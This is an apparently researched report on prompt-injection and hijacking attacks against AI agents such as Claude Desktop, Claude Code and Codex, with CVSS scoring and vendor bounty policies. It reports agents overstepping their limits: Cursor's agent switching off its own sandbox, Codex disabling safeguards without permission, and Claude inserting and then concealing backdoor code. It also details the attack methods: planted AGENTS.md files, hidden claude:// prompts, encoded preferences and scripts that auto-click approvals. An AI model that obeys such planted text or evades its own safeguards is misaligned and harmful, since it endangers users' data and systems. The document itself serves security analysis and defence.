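Anthropic's comparison with third-party software is partly right. Anyone who installs a program with access to their files takes a risk, and the operating system won't protect them from a bad choice. But the usual danger of third-party software is a dishonest or careless publisher, and Desktop Commander worked as its publisher intended. The harm came from someone who had no relationship with the user and whose words Claude mistook for the user's.

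In this situation, Claude is what security researchers have long called a confused deputy, a program that an outsider tricks into using its legitimate authority on his behalf. The user authorised Claude to run commands for her. It is hard to argue that she also authorised anyone who can send her an invitation, even if she turned off the prompts. She may have turned them off because she thought every command would come from her own requests.

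LayerX also overstates its case when it claims that there is no legitimate scenario in which calendar text should reach a command-running tool without explicit consent. A programmer might well put "update the project and build it" in her own calendar and expect her agent to do it. An attacker could use exactly the same words, but a calendar normally records who created an event. Checking who created it, or asking the user once before outside text leads to a command, would address the worst of this case while still letting Claude combine tools.

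The outside experts CSO Online interviewed disagreed about whether to expect such a check. Roy Ben Alta, who runs an AI company, said that the purpose of an agent is to chain actions together and that businesses should control which extensions their staff install. Rock Lambros, who runs a security firm, pointed out that Anthropic had already built a sandbox for Claude Code and then released Desktop Extensions without one. Lambros's point seems stronger, because Anthropic already knew how to limit the damage in a similar product. Paz expected a proper fix to require weeks of work and a full redesign.

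Anthropic's reply therefore shows that the attack threatens only people with a particular set-up, but not that the product behaved as those people would have wanted.

### Friendly Fire needed no extensions

The argument about extensions doesn't apply to Friendly Fire, an attack that uses none. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, published it in 2026. The attack targets Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex when a user asks them to check someone else's code for security problems.

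AI Now copied an ordinary open-source library and added files to it. The library's documentation then recommended running an included security check, which secretly launched a hostile program disguised as a harmless one. The user asked the agent to perform security testing on the library. The agent read the documentation, inspected the check, decided that it was safe and useful for the task, and ran it. AI Now put no open orders to the agent in the text because it expected the agents' safeguards to catch them.

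Claude Code and Codex were each running in a mode that approves most commands automatically. In Claude Code's auto mode, a second AI system checks each command and asks the user only about those it classifies as sensitive. Codex's auto-review similarly handles approval requests that would otherwise wait for a person. The makers present these modes as safer than switching off all checks, and as a way to let an agent work on a long task unattended.

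AI Now designed the attack for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and found that it also worked, unchanged, on Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 (in Codex). In some runs Sonnet 5 noticed that the added files did not belong to the original library, and Opus 4.8 sometimes noticed that the program didn't match its supposed source code, but both still ran the program. Friendly Fire shows that the attack is possible, but AI Now doesn't report how often it succeeded, saying only that it repeated the attack "numerous times, with success".

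This depends far less on the user's choices. She has installed only the maker's own product and asked for something that both companies advertise. She has also kept an automated check in place, but it let the hostile program through. Anthropic tells Claude Code users that they are responsible for reviewing proposed commands before approving them. That rule is reasonable when the user sees the commands, but auto mode is designed so that she doesn't have to see most of them.

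The attacker, on the other hand, needs more than for the calendar attack, where anyone can send an invitation. Friendly Fire requires hostile files in a library that the victim will review. AI Now put the files into its own local copy of the library, so it did not demonstrate this step. It cites real cases in which attackers tampered with popular packages, and one in which the maintainer of a testing tool planted instructions for AI agents to delete code. Claude Code detected and stopped that cruder attempt. AI Now also ended its demonstration once the hostile program was running, and did not try to break out of a sandbox.

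AI Now concludes that nobody should let an agent read untrusted material while it can run code or reach critical systems. That may be sensible for a power station, but it would rule out nearly everything most programmers use these agents for. A demonstration without a success rate is also weak evidence for so broad a rule.

### What the severity score counts

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) turns answers to a fixed set of questions into a severity score from 0 to 10. FIRST, an international association of security teams, maintains it. People who find vulnerabilities can score them themselves, and Paz did so here using versions 3.0 and 4.0, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

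LayerX did not publish its answers, but under version 3 the ones that matter can be inferred from its score, because only one combination of answers to the first five questions below can produce 10.0. Anthropic gave no score, so the last column shows the answers its arguments would imply.

| Field | What it asks | Behind LayerX's 10.0 | On Anthropic's assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | From where can the attacker strike? | Network | Network |
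| Attack complexity | Must conditions outside his control hold? | Low | High |
| Privileges required | Does he need an account or rights first? | None | None |
| User interaction | Must another person take part? | None | Required |
| Scope | Does the harm cross a security boundary? | Changed | Unchanged |
| Attack requirements (version 4.0 only) | Does the attack need a particular set-up? | None | Present |

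Scope is "unchanged" in the last column because Anthropic says extensions only ever have the access the user gave them, so no boundary was crossed.

FIRST's formula for version 3.1 first measures how easy the attack is:

E = 8.22 × vector × complexity × privileges × interaction

Each answer has a fixed weight. A network attack counts 0.85 and no required privileges another 0.85. Low complexity counts 0.77 and high complexity 0.44. No user interaction counts 0.85, and required interaction 0.62. On the two sets of assumptions this gives

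LayerX: 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89

Anthropic: 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.44 × 0.85 × 0.62 = 1.62

The second part measures the damage. An attack that lets someone read, change and destroy everything scores 6.05 on this part if scope is changed and 5.87 if it is not. When scope is changed, the formula multiplies the sum of the two parts by 1.08 and caps the result at 10. It rounds all final scores up to one decimal place.

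LayerX: 1.08 × (6.05 + 3.89) = 10.7, capped at 10.0

Anthropic: 5.87 + 1.62 = 7.49, rounded up to 7.5

Attack complexity affects LayerX's score the most. Changing that rating alone lowers the score to 9.0, compared with 9.6 for user interaction and 9.8 for scope.

Whether attack complexity should be rated "high" depends on the version of the scoring standard. Version 3.0 lists particular configuration settings among the conditions that can make an attack complex. Under version 3.1, assessors assume that the vulnerable configuration is already in place. Anthropic's main argument is that the user must first have installed the tools and allowed them to run without prompts. Under the 3.1 rule, that argument cannot lower the score, and the remaining two changes lower it only to 8.8.

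Version 4.0 gave such conditions their own field, called attack requirements, and replaced the formula with a table of ranked cases. LayerX's answers again produce 10.0 if the harm spreads to other systems, and 9.3 if it stays on the one computer. Adding attack requirements lowers the 9.3 only to 9.2. Version 4.0 also has a "passive" grade of user interaction for ordinary use, such as visiting a web page. Choosing that grade alone lowers the 9.3 to 8.7, and combining it with attack requirements lowers it to 7.7. Geordie AI estimated 7.6 to 8.0 for the same attack but did not show its answers.

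LayerX's answer on user interaction is its least defensible. Its own demonstration starts with a person typing a request, and FIRST counts even a visit to a web page as interaction. Geordie AI compares the attack to Log4Shell, a 2021 flaw that scored 10.0 because an attacker could run code on a server by sending it a message, with no person involved. The calendar attack does need a person to make a request, unless the agent checks the calendar on its own schedule.

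With that answer corrected, the flaw would still be rated "high", the label FIRST gives to scores from 7.0 to 8.9. The score is meant to measure how severe an attack is where it works, not how many people are exposed. It also can't reflect Anthropic's position that the behaviour is not a vulnerability in its product.

### What the makers will pay for

Companies also reveal what they count as a vulnerability through their bug bounties, the rewards they offer outsiders for reporting security problems.

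OpenAI (2026) has the clearest rule on prompt injection. In March it opened a Safety Bug Bounty that accepts cases where an attacker's text hijacks a victim's agent and makes it do something harmful or leak sensitive information, provided the attack works at least 50% of the time. The programme covers problems that pose a real risk "even if they don’t meet the criteria for a security vulnerability", so OpenAI can pay for reports of hijacked agents without deciding whether they meet those criteria. Jailbreaks, in which users get a model to break its own rules, don't qualify.

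The 50% threshold keeps out reports that nobody can reproduce, but it is a poor measure of danger. An attack that works 10% of the time would not qualify, even though an attacker who sent it to 1,000 people with the right set-up could expect to hijack about 100 agents.

Anthropic's rules of May 2026 never mention prompt injection by name. They cover flaws in the company's infrastructure and code, and exclude jailbreaks and other problems with what the model writes. Anthropic welcomes reports of ways around the dialog in which Claude Code asks for permission to run a command, but warns that many will duplicate problems it is already fixing. But if the user has let Claude Code edit files without asking, and other software on the machine then runs one of those files, the rules hold her responsible and do not count this as a vulnerability. Anthropic's reply to LayerX follows the same logic, treating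 what happens after the user turns off a prompt as her responsibility.

Microsoft and Google have also paid bounties for reports of prompt injection. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* describes how the researcher Aonan Guan hijacked agents from all three companies with text in places such as the title of a proposed code change. These agents ran inside automated jobs on GitHub, not on anyone's personal computer, and leaked secret keys. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, first dismissed the report as a known issue that it could not reproduce, then paid $500. Google paid an undisclosed amount.

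Anthropic rated Guan's attack 9.4 out of 10 for severity, paid him $100 and added a warning to its documentation. Its May 2026 rules set $100 as the reward for a report that leads the company to document a risk. This suggests that Anthropic can consider an injection attack critical and still treat a warning to users as an adequate response.

By these standards, OpenAI might have rewarded the calendar attack if it had worked on one of OpenAI's agents more than half the time. AI Now says that Friendly Fire falls outside both companies' disclosure policies. But OpenAI's March rules cover its browser agent, ChatGPT Agent and "similar agentic products", which could well include Codex. Without a success rate, no one can tell whether Friendly Fire meets the 50% threshold.

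A company can reward someone for reporting a flaw without telling its users about it. None of the three companies published an advisory about Guan's findings or assigned a CVE, the public catalogue number that security software uses to recognise a known flaw. The Next Web points out that vulnerability scanners won't flag the old versions, and people still running those versions may never learn that they are exposed.

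## Does the user have to be tricked?

An attacker can sometimes exploit a desktop agent by deceiving only the agent, whereas many attacks on computer users begin by deceiving a person, for instance with an email that gets her to open an attachment or type her password into a fake page. The agent's user may never see anything suspicious, but she nearly always has to do something first, such as start the agent in a particular folder, click a link, trust a project or install an add-on. This requirement protects her less if she would have taken that step anyway.

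### A text file in the Downloads folder

In October 2026 the security firm Forever Security stopped a customer's coding agent from installing function-color, a known malicious package from npm, the public library of JavaScript code. The instruction to install it came from a text file called AGENTS.md in the customer's Downloads folder. Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* reports that nobody had put the file there or knew how it had arrived.

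Programmers write AGENTS.md files to give agents standing instructions for a project, such as which tools to use and how to run the tests. According to *AGENTS.md*, a reference page on the format, more than 60,000 open-source projects have adopted the format. Codex reads the file when it starts, and Claude Code has an equivalent called CLAUDE.md. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* says that agents trust these files by design. An agent that reads a planted AGENTS.md is therefore mistaken only about who wrote the instructions, whereas Claude, in the calendar attack, mistook an event for an instruction.

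Trusting the file makes sense if only the user and her colleagues can put things in the folder. The Downloads folder is different because a web page can save a file there without a click and choose its name and contents. Clubic's *Codex et Claude Code peuvent être piégés par un fichier* says that Chrome, Edge and Firefox don't ask where to put each download, and that the news site BleepingComputer checked a demonstration with a harmless file. Playtech's *Un simplu fișier descărcat de pe internet poate transforma ChatGPT Codex* adds that silent saving depends on the browser and its settings. Operating systems make the user approve a downloaded program before it first runs, but they have no such check for text files. A text file can't run by itself, but an agent can carry out the commands written in it.

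Once the file is in the Downloads folder, the user must still open Codex there and give it a task, though any task will do. Codex follows an AGENTS.md only in a folder it trusts, according to Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder*, and Downloads qualifies once the user has worked there. In Forever Security's tests, before starting the user's task, Codex added a server called "project tools" to its own settings and then installed the package. Those settings apply to the whole computer, so every later Codex session, in any folder, also runs the attacker's command.

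Codex ran the attacker's program in more than 90% of attempts. Most attempts used a harmless substitute that opened the calculator. The researchers ran the real package once, on an isolated virtual machine. The planted file is 13 KB long and reads like a dull engineering guide. Its length and style help because Codex refuses a short request to install the package.

It is a little surprising that Codex could do all this. As of March 2026, OpenAI's *Codex* documentation described a default in which the agent has no network access and a sandbox typically confines it to its working folder. Downloading a package requires the network, and the settings file is outside Downloads, so a user with those defaults should expect at least one approval prompt. Gal Weizman, one of the two researchers, suggests a possible explanation in Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code,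 Cursor, Copilot, Codex*, saying that agents in the Downloads research switched off their own safeguards without asking permission.

Claude Code was harder to fool, and the researchers had to write their own CLAUDE.md for it. In the file, they instructed the agent to save a small settings change, which they presented as the company's internal gateway. The change sends Claude Code's requests to the attacker's server, and each request includes the login token that keeps the user signed in. The researchers replayed a captured token and took over the account without running any code on the computer. Claude made the change in about 50% of tests. Claude Code normally asks a person to approve such a change, so an attacker may need the user, as well as the model, to believe the gateway story.

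The next time Claude Code starts in that folder, the attacker's server can answer in place of the model and send commands for the agent to run with its sandbox off. In about a fifth of tests, the attack didn't need a new session because Claude immediately started a helper agent that connected through the attacker's server.

Forever Security says that about half of its customers open agents in the Downloads folder, and Clubic reports that Claude Code started there more than 1,300 times. The customer figure doesn't show how many people do this, because the customers are companies, and a company presumably counts even if only one employee has done it. Companies that pay for agent monitoring probably also use agents more than most. In Forever Security's own tests, the attack needs an agent that someone has opened in the folder with the planted file, which contradicts the firm's executive summary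 that everyone who runs such an assistant and uses a browser is exposed.

David (2026) stresses in *AGENTS.md in Downloads* that Forever Security also could not establish how the file reached the customer's computer. A web page could have delivered it, but there are other possible routes. For example, NVIDIA's researchers built a malicious code library that wrote an AGENTS.md into a Codex project during set-up. OpenAI replied that this adds little risk beyond what a compromised library already poses. That is reasonable for a library, which can run code without the agent's help, but not for a web page that can only save a text file. An attacker who controls such a page gains a great deal if an agent then follows the file's instructions.

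OpenAI and Anthropic could do more to prevent this attack, although Forever Security says they have nothing to patch because an agent that follows the instructions file in its folder is working as designed. macOS already labels files that come from the internet so that it can ask before running them, and an agent could check for a similar label before following an instructions file. It could also ignore instructions files in Downloads. Either change would make this route much harder to exploit, but wouldn't help against a file inside a project that the user has copied from elsewhere. Until then, the firm advises keeping agents out of Downloads and reading any AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md that you didn't write.

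### One click on a link

Claude Desktop opens links that begin with claude://, much as an email program opens mailto: links, and these links can contain a prompt. Oasis Security's *Hijacking Claude Desktop Through the claude:// URL Scheme* describes a flaw, which the firm called PromptFiction, in which the app sent the prompt immediately, before the user could read it. On Claude's website, a similar link fills in the message box, and the user still has to press Enter.

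The prompt appeared in the conversation afterwards, but the app shortened long messages and hid the rest behind "show more". Oasis Security therefore began the prompt with a cheerful, harmless request for a picture made of typed characters and put the real instructions further down. The user saw that request and, soon after, the picture.

On a standard install, even with no extensions or connected services, the attacker could steal earlier conversations. *PromptFiction* (Luz, 2026) points out that for a business user these might include source code, unreleased plans and customer data. Claude's sandbox lets it reach Anthropic's service, where anyone can have an account. The attacker put the key to his account in the prompt, and Claude uploaded the conversations to that account.

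The attack could go further if she had installed Filesystem Server, Anthropic's extension for reading and writing local files. Depending on her settings, Claude might have to ask before each write, and a request to save a file she never asked for would look suspicious. To avoid this, Oasis Security's hidden prompt told Claude to do nothing at first except print the picture. From then on, Claude was to begin every Python or JavaScript file with a few lines that connect to the attacker's "remote debugger", a tool for inspecting a running program from another computer. The prompt also told Claude not to mention these lines again.

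Later in the same session, the user asks for a script that checks a news feed every hour. Claude writes it with the extra lines at the top. If an approval prompt appears, she allows the write because she asked for the file. When she runs the script, it connects to the attacker, who can now run code on her computer.

Oasis Security writes that a single click has become code execution, which is a bit too simple. The user must also have the extension, ask for code in the same session, allow the write and run the result without noticing the extra lines. But the attacker doesn't have to trick her into any of that, because she does it for her own reasons, and a programmer might do it several times a day. Oasis Security also doesn't say how often Claude complied with the theft of conversations or the delayed instruction.

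Even the click could be reasonable. Oasis Security had previously found a way to place a Google ad that displayed the genuine claude.com address but sent the visitor elsewhere. Combined with PromptFiction, such an ad could start the attacker's prompt running in the app when someone searched for Claude and clicked on what looked like its official site. Anthropic has since closed that route.

Anthropic also fixed the main flaw. From version 1.1.2321, Claude Desktop puts the text in the message box and waits for the user to send it. Oasis Security published its findings in July 2026, and another researcher had independently reported the same problem. Anthropic had refused to fix the calendar attack because the user had installed and authorised the tools involved. It could not make that argument here, because the app skipped the user's consent on a standard install.

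With the fix, the attacker again has to deceive the user, because she must send the prompt herself. Some people will send it without reading to the end, but they at least have a chance to notice the deception.

### Opening and trusting someone else's project

Many coding agents now include a browser to preview websites they are building or read documentation. On 29 October 2026, a week after its report on the Downloads folder, Forever Security published flaws in the built-in browsers of Cursor, GitHub Copilot, Codex, Microsoft's code editor VS Code and Claude Desktop. It calls the pattern EMBRACE. The firm sells monitoring for agents, but KIberblick's *Eingebaute Browser in KI-Tools angreifbar* (2026) finds the technical details well documented.

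An ordinary browser treats every page as hostile. It doesn't let a page run commands on the computer or a local file read the user's other files, and only the browser itself can write to the address bar. The makers of the five products relaxed these rules to make their browsers more useful to agents, and Forever Security found that one of them failed in each product.

In Codex, VS Code and Claude Desktop, a single local page could read the rest of the disk. The attacker prepares a project that looks like a boring financial report. The user opens it, marks the folder as trusted and asks the assistant to set up the project by following the README, the file with installation instructions. The assistant offers a link to a page in the project, and when she clicks it, nothing visible happens.

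VS Code and Claude Desktop tried to confine such a page to its project folder, but their check didn't cover web workers, which are background scripts that a page can start. Codex had no folder check. The script finds files worth stealing by mapping the disk from the hidden index files that macOS leaves in every folder the user has opened in Finder. On Forever Security's own machine, it collected and sent out login keys for servers and npm, as well as files in which programmers keep passwords.

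This attack requires more from the user than PromptFiction did, but nothing unusual for a programmer trying out someone else's code. Her own assistant gives her the link, so she has little reason to be suspicious. Other attacks on projects don't need a click. Help Net Security's *Hidden instructions in README files can make AI agents leak data* reports tests in which a malicious step in the README, disguised as normal set-up, led agents to send out sensitive data in up to 85% of cases.

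Anthropic and Microsoft declined Forever Security's reports. They pointed to Workspace Trust, the prompt that asks developers whether they trust a project folder. Weizman replied that an AI tool is unusable in a project the user doesn't trust, "so everyone just hits 'Trust'", and that the prompt gives no protection.

The makers have a point, because a malicious project can do serious harm without a flaw in the browser. Google Cloud describes a real "coding challenge" that contained a settings file. The editor reads this file when the user opens the folder, which leads to hidden code being downloaded and run. Google's analysts linked the challenge to a known attacker. If a user trusts a project like this and runs its code, a page that can read her files adds little to the danger.

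A user who clicks "Trust" may only want to look at the preview. VS Code and Claude Desktop were both designed to confine a page to its folder, which suggests that their makers never meant trust to cover the whole disk. Weizman goes too far when he says that the prompt gives no protection, since a cautious user can refuse a stranger's project or read it without an agent. He also gives no figures for how many people accept the prompt. Still, the product barely works unless the user clicks "Trust", so it is hard to treat that click as informed consent.

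Anthropic's decisions are hard to reconcile. It declined a report that Forever Security filed on 23 July but accepted one that another firm, Noma Security, filed the next day. Noma's report may have contained something that Forever Security's did not. But if both described the same flaw, the trust prompt wasn't a good reason to reject Forever Security's report. By 29 October, all five products except Codex and VS Code had a fix, and OpenAI had not answered the report it received on 27 July.

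An attacker could exploit Cursor's flaw through a web page, without needing a project. The page showed the user a button labelled "Start setup" and hid a command for the agent behind it. The agent read the command and asked to run it, and the user could approve it by pressing Enter once. When Cursor's sandbox blocked the command, the agent switched the sandbox off and tried again, although the page contained no instruction to do so. The attack depends on the model and doesn't work every time. Cursor fixed the flaw on 1 October.

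### Installing a skill or an extension

Users also give agents new abilities by installing skills. According to ThreatDown's *Weaponizing autonomy*, a skill is a folder containing a file called SKILL.md, which has instructions for a particular job, and it can include programs for the agent to run. Anthropic developed the format and published it as an open standard in late 2025. OpenClaw users can get skills from ClawHub, a public registry where anyone can publish them.

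The harmful part of a skill may be ordinary prose. gu-log's *From Magic to Malware* (2026) argues that this makes people less careful, because they don't expect a text document to be dangerous and take a high download count as a sign that a skill is legitimate. *clawhub supply chain attack* describes an attack in which the malicious instructions are in documentation that the model treats as directions. One of these instructions is a command that removes the label macOS puts on downloaded files, so the program runs without macOS prompting the user for approval. The program then copies the user's files to the attacker's server and can delete the originals.

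*VeriGrey* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether OpenClaw would follow 10 malicious skills once the user had installed them. It found versions of all 10 that worked when OpenClaw ran on the model Kimi-K2.5, and versions of nine that worked on Claude Opus 4.6.

Their method shows why a model that refuses a malicious instruction at first may still follow a later version. It starts with a crude instruction, such as one to read a secret file and send its contents to a website. Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, ignored one like this. The method then rewrites the instruction so that the harmful step looks necessary for the job the user requested. After each attempt, it records which tools the agent called and in what order. If a new version makes the agent behave in a new way, the method keeps that version as a starting point for more rewriting, even if the attack failed.

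The result of nine out of 10 for Opus 4.6 therefore means that a persistent search found a working version of nine skills, not that the agent obeyed 90% of the time. An attacker could do that search in private, as Zenity Labs did with its calendar invitation, and publish only the version that works.

Attackers have put malicious add-ons for agents into older registries too. In February 2026, the security firm Socket identified at least 19 malicious packages in one campaign on npm, according to The Hacker News' *Malicious npm Packages Harvest Crypto Keys, CI Secrets, and API Tokens* (2026). Several had names that are easy to type by accident, including "claud-code" and "opencraw". The malware stole passwords directly and could also add a fake MCP server to Claude Desktop, Claude Code, Cursor and other tools. The server offered three harmless-looking tools, each with hidden instructions for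 the agent to collect login keys. This stage waited two to four days before starting, by which time the user might well have forgotten the installation.

In another case, checking an add-on before installing it would not have helped. TechRadar's *OpenAI Codex tool with over 29,000 downloads* describes codexui-android, a package with more than 29,000 weekly downloads that let people use Codex remotely. It worked as advertised, but about a month after it appeared, an update on npm began stealing users' Codex login tokens, one of which never expires. The code on GitHub stayed clean throughout, so inspecting it there would not have revealed the theft.

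Anthropic advises people to use skills only from trusted sources and to check them first, according to The CyberSec Guru's *Claude-Provided Malware Link Leads to Hack*. This is good advice, but a trusted source can be compromised. On 17 February 2026 someone used a stolen publishing credential to release an unauthorized update of Cline, a popular coding assistant, that also quietly installed OpenClaw. People downloaded the update about 4,000 times in the eight hours before Cline's makers replaced it, according to The Hacker News' *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems* (2026). The damage was probably small, because OpenClaw isn't malicious and the update didn't start it.

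The users had chosen the right product from the right place, so nobody had tricked them in any ordinary sense. The attacker may not have tricked anyone at all. Cline's developers used Claude to sort incoming bug reports, and the researcher Adnan Khan had found that text in a report's title could hijack Claude and lead to the theft of publishing credentials. It is not known whether the attacker did this. If he did, he reached thousands of machines by hijacking one agent on the developers' side.

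### How this differs from phishing

The user usually plays a more innocent part in an attack on an agent than in a phishing attack. A phishing email has to persuade someone to do the harmful thing herself, such as run a program or give away a password.

| Attack | What the user still does | What the agent does for the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Planted AGENTS.md, Codex | Opens the agent in a trusted Downloads folder and gives it any task | Changes its settings and installs the malware |
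| PromptFiction, standard install | Clicks a link | Collects old conversations and uploads them |
| PromptFiction, coding set-up | Clicks a link, then asks for a script, allows the write and runs it | Adds the attacker's lines to the script |
| EMBRACE, reading files | Trusts a project, asks for set-up and clicks the assistant's link | Presents the malicious page as part of the set-up |
| Malicious skill | Chooses and installs the skill | Follows its instructions and runs its commands |

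The right-hand column lists most of what a phisher once had to talk a person into doing. Michael Bargury of Zenity prefers the word "persuasion" to "prompt injection", according to SC Media's *Agentic anarchy*. His team also showed that a hijacked agent can get past one-time login codes. A phisher normally has to get the victim to hand over the code before it expires, but the hijacked Claude browser extension waited for the email with the code and read it. This wouldn't work for a code sent only to the user's phone, unless the agent can read messages there too.

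Agents can also choose what to install. Many websites now publish files called llms.txt, which explain the site to AI systems. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* describes researchers who examined 6,214 domains belonging to large companies and defence contractors. They found 120 sites whose files mentioned packages or domain names that nobody had registered. The researchers registered some of the names and put up harmless packages that would report back when installed. Within an hour, they received a report from a machine at a Fortune 500 company, and a few dozen more followed. An attacker could do the same without sending anyone a message, as long as someone gives an agent permission to run commands and a task that leads it to one of these files.

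An attacker still needs the user when the agent lacks something only she can supply. For example, the flaw in GitHub Copilot's built-in browser let a malicious page show github.com/login in the address bar above a fake sign-in form. The agent's list of tabs showed the same false address, but the user still had to type in her password. This is phishing, but more convincing than usual, because even someone who checks the address would see the right one. GitHub fixed the flaw on 13 October. Attackers also still ask people to install things, for instance with a fake error message about a missing tool.

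The usual phishing advice, to check the sender and address and be wary of urgent requests, can still help with a strange link or a skill from an unknown publisher. It doesn't help with an AGENTS.md that the user has never seen. However, Anthropic could restore the missing send button for everyone who updated Claude Desktop, while a company has no similar way to make all its employees more careful.

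## What can be done from a stolen account, a browser extension or the network?

An attacker who controls the user's email, or an extension in her browser, can sometimes make an agent run commands on her computer that he couldn't run himself. The agent receives his instructions as if the user had typed them or saved them in her settings. He doesn't have to hide anything in a web page, so training the model to distrust web pages may not make the attack any harder.

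These footholds are useful to an attacker even if the victim has never used an agent. Someone who can read her email can reset her passwords, and a malicious extension can copy what she sees in the browser. The difference between the last two columns is the risk the agent adds.

| Foothold | Without the agent | Through the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Her email inbox | Read her mail and enter accounts that accept a login or reset by email | Run commands on her computer |
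| An extension that can run scripts on claude.ai | Read and change that site, including her conversations | Run commands on her computer, or have Claude read her email, depending on which Claude product she uses |
| A web page she visits | Run a script confined to that page | Send prompts to the agent in her browser, until Anthropic fixed the flaw |
| A network connection to an agent that requires no login | Contact the program | Use everything the agent can use |

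### From an inbox to the computer

Researchers at the security firm Pentera were testing a service that gathers its customers' email in one place. They broke in and could read thousands of live inboxes. *AI Double Agent* (Avraham and Spektor) describes how they then used Claude Desktop to get from an inbox onto somebody's computer.

The researchers first entered the victim's Claude account, using a login link or password reset sent to her inbox. They then pasted their own instructions into Personal Preferences, a text box where users tell Claude their name, preferred tone and way of working. Claude applies this text to every conversation and syncs it to every device on the account. The researchers encoded the instructions so that anyone who glanced at the box would see a meaningless string. When the victim next opened Claude Desktop, the instructions had already synced, and the app had not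 warned her or asked her to sign in again.

The instructions told Claude to check quietly which tools it had. If it found Desktop Commander, the extension from the calendar attack, it ran the attacker's command while answering the user. In the demonstration, the command printed the computer's environment settings, the user's name and the contents of her home folder. The researchers also had Claude contact their server at every message and run any commands it found there, so they could change the commands at any time.

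If Claude found no such extension, it showed the user a fake error. In the demonstration, the user asked how to create a user in claude.ai and got an error code, step-by-step instructions for installing Desktop Commander, and a link to its genuine installation page. She installed the extension and typed "try again now", and Claude ran the command.

Avraham and Spektor advertise the attack as needing no phishing email and no malware. That is fair if the extension is already installed, but the fake error is itself a form of phishing. It might well work better than an email, because the request comes from an assistant that the user chose and uses daily. Avraham and Spektor expect most people to follow the instructions, but they don't report trying the attack on anyone who didn't know it was a test.

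They also give no success rate and don't name the model. A string that decodes to "run this command quietly and invent an error" looks nothing like an ordinary preference, and a newer model might refuse it. But the text is stored where Claude is supposed to find the user's wishes, so Claude has a good reason to obey it. The low attack rates that Anthropic and OpenAI report for their latest models come mostly from tests of instructions planted in outside content, so we can't use them to judge how those models treat a poisoned preference.

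The attack also lasts longer than PromptFiction, which put one prompt into one conversation. The preferences apply to every conversation until someone clears them. A victim who discovers the break-in and changes her email password may lock the attacker out of her inbox while the agent on her computer keeps following his instructions.

Access to the victim's inbox is enough only if the Claude account accepts a login by email. A company that makes its staff sign in through its own identity system would probably block this route. Another possible route is a login token like the one Forever Security captured from Claude Code, if such a token allows changes to the preferences. Darktrace has shown what an attacker can do with a stolen Claude API key, but the attacker must first compromise the developer's machine, according to Help Net Security's *Stolen Claude API keys can turn Claude Code into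 a remote-controlled implant* (2026).

### Did anything break?

Pentera reported its findings to Anthropic in November 2025. Anthropic replied that the findings did not describe a vulnerability within the scope of its programme. It said that preferences, skills and MCP connectors are meant to be able to run code through the app, and that Pentera had shown "expected functionality". It added that it was already planning improvements in line with Pentera's recommendations.

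Avraham and Spektor agree with much of this. They write that the model did nothing wrong, and they call the features involved design choices, not bugs. They worry about the combination of settings that sync without a new login, an extension that lets a chat window run commands, and a user who trusts the chat window because it has always been helpful. Both sides accept that every part worked as its maker intended, so their disagreement is much narrower than the one between Anthropic and LayerX over the calendar attack.

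Anthropic has a reasonable point about accounts. A service has to treat whoever signs in as the user, so it can't protect the account owner's settings from someone who has their login. It would be odd to call every consequence of a stolen password a product flaw.

The reply is less convincing about what a stolen password should let an attacker do. Anthropic relied on the user's consent in the calendar dispute, but here she didn't write the preferences. In the version with the fake error, she didn't really choose the extension either, because she installed it on the attacker's instructions. The gap also looks fairly easy to narrow. Claude Desktop could show her any change to the preferences made on another device and apply it only after she confirms it on the computer, which an attacker with access only to her inbox couldn't do.

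Pentera's demonstration also bears on the calendar dispute. Anthropic said that Desktop Commander runs without prompts only if the user has allowed it to. In Pentera's second version, the extension was newly installed, and Avraham and Spektor describe no approval prompt between the installation and the command. This fits LayerX's account better than Anthropic's, but Avraham and Spektor may have approved a prompt without mentioning it.

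They add that Claude Cowork, which Anthropic released after they had finished, makes the attack easier because the attacker no longer needs an extension. That is plausible but untested. According to Anthropic's *Release notes*, Cowork originally ran in an isolated virtual machine on the user's computer, with access to local files. A command sent through it would have started inside that machine. It might have reached the files she had shared, but it would have needed a further step to reach the rest of her system.

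### An extension that gives orders to Claude Desktop

Browsers let extensions read and change web pages but not run arbitrary commands on the computer. In November 2026, Gal Weizman of Forever Security showed that an extension could get Claude to run them. He calls the attack ThisBash.

The attack depends on Dispatch, a feature that Anthropic launched in March 2026 to let people send tasks from their phones to Claude Desktop. Weizman reports in *ThisBash Escape* that Dispatch also accepted tasks from any signed-in session on claude.ai. The website didn't link to Dispatch, so users were unlikely to know this, but a script running on the site could still open it.

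In the test, the script opened Dispatch and asked Claude to install a package from npm. Claude hesitated because it didn't recognise the package, but went ahead after the script sent a reassuring message, again in the user's name. Claude also asked for approval before acting, but the prompts appeared on the page that the script controlled. Once a second, the script clicked any "Allow" button it found there. The package's installation script then opened the Calculator app.

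An attacker who controls an extension is in a much better position than one who plants text in a calendar. Planted text has to persuade the model in one go, while an attacker with an extension can read Claude's objections and answer them, which Weizman calls "prompt forcing". Claude behaved rather well in his test, since it doubted the package and asked permission, but both times it put the question to the attacker.

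He wrote the four prompts by hand, though, and doesn't say how often they work. An extension on thousands of computers would meet objections that its author hadn't foreseen. The author could presumably have another language model answer them, but the test didn't include that.

The conditions for this attack are fairly demanding. The Hacker News' *Malicious Browser Extensions Could Use Claude Dispatch to Run Code* (2026) lists an extension that can run scripts on claude.ai and a user who is signed in to both the website and Claude Desktop, with Dispatch turned on. The computer must be awake and Claude Desktop open. Anthropic also requires a paid individual plan and the mobile app for Dispatch. None of these conditions requires the user to act on the day of the attack.

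An attacker could take over an extension that was legitimate when the user installed it and send out a malicious update, like the one that turned codexui-android malicious. He could also exploit a flaw in an extension that is still legitimate. Many common extensions, such as ad blockers and spelling checkers, run on every site the user visits, including claude.ai.

Weizman acknowledges that a malicious extension is "already a serious compromise" without Claude, because it can steal information and act in the user's signed-in accounts. But even an extension that reads every web page can't by itself open the folder where a programmer keeps her login keys. It could do so through Dispatch if Claude has permission to open that folder.

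### Reaching a second computer

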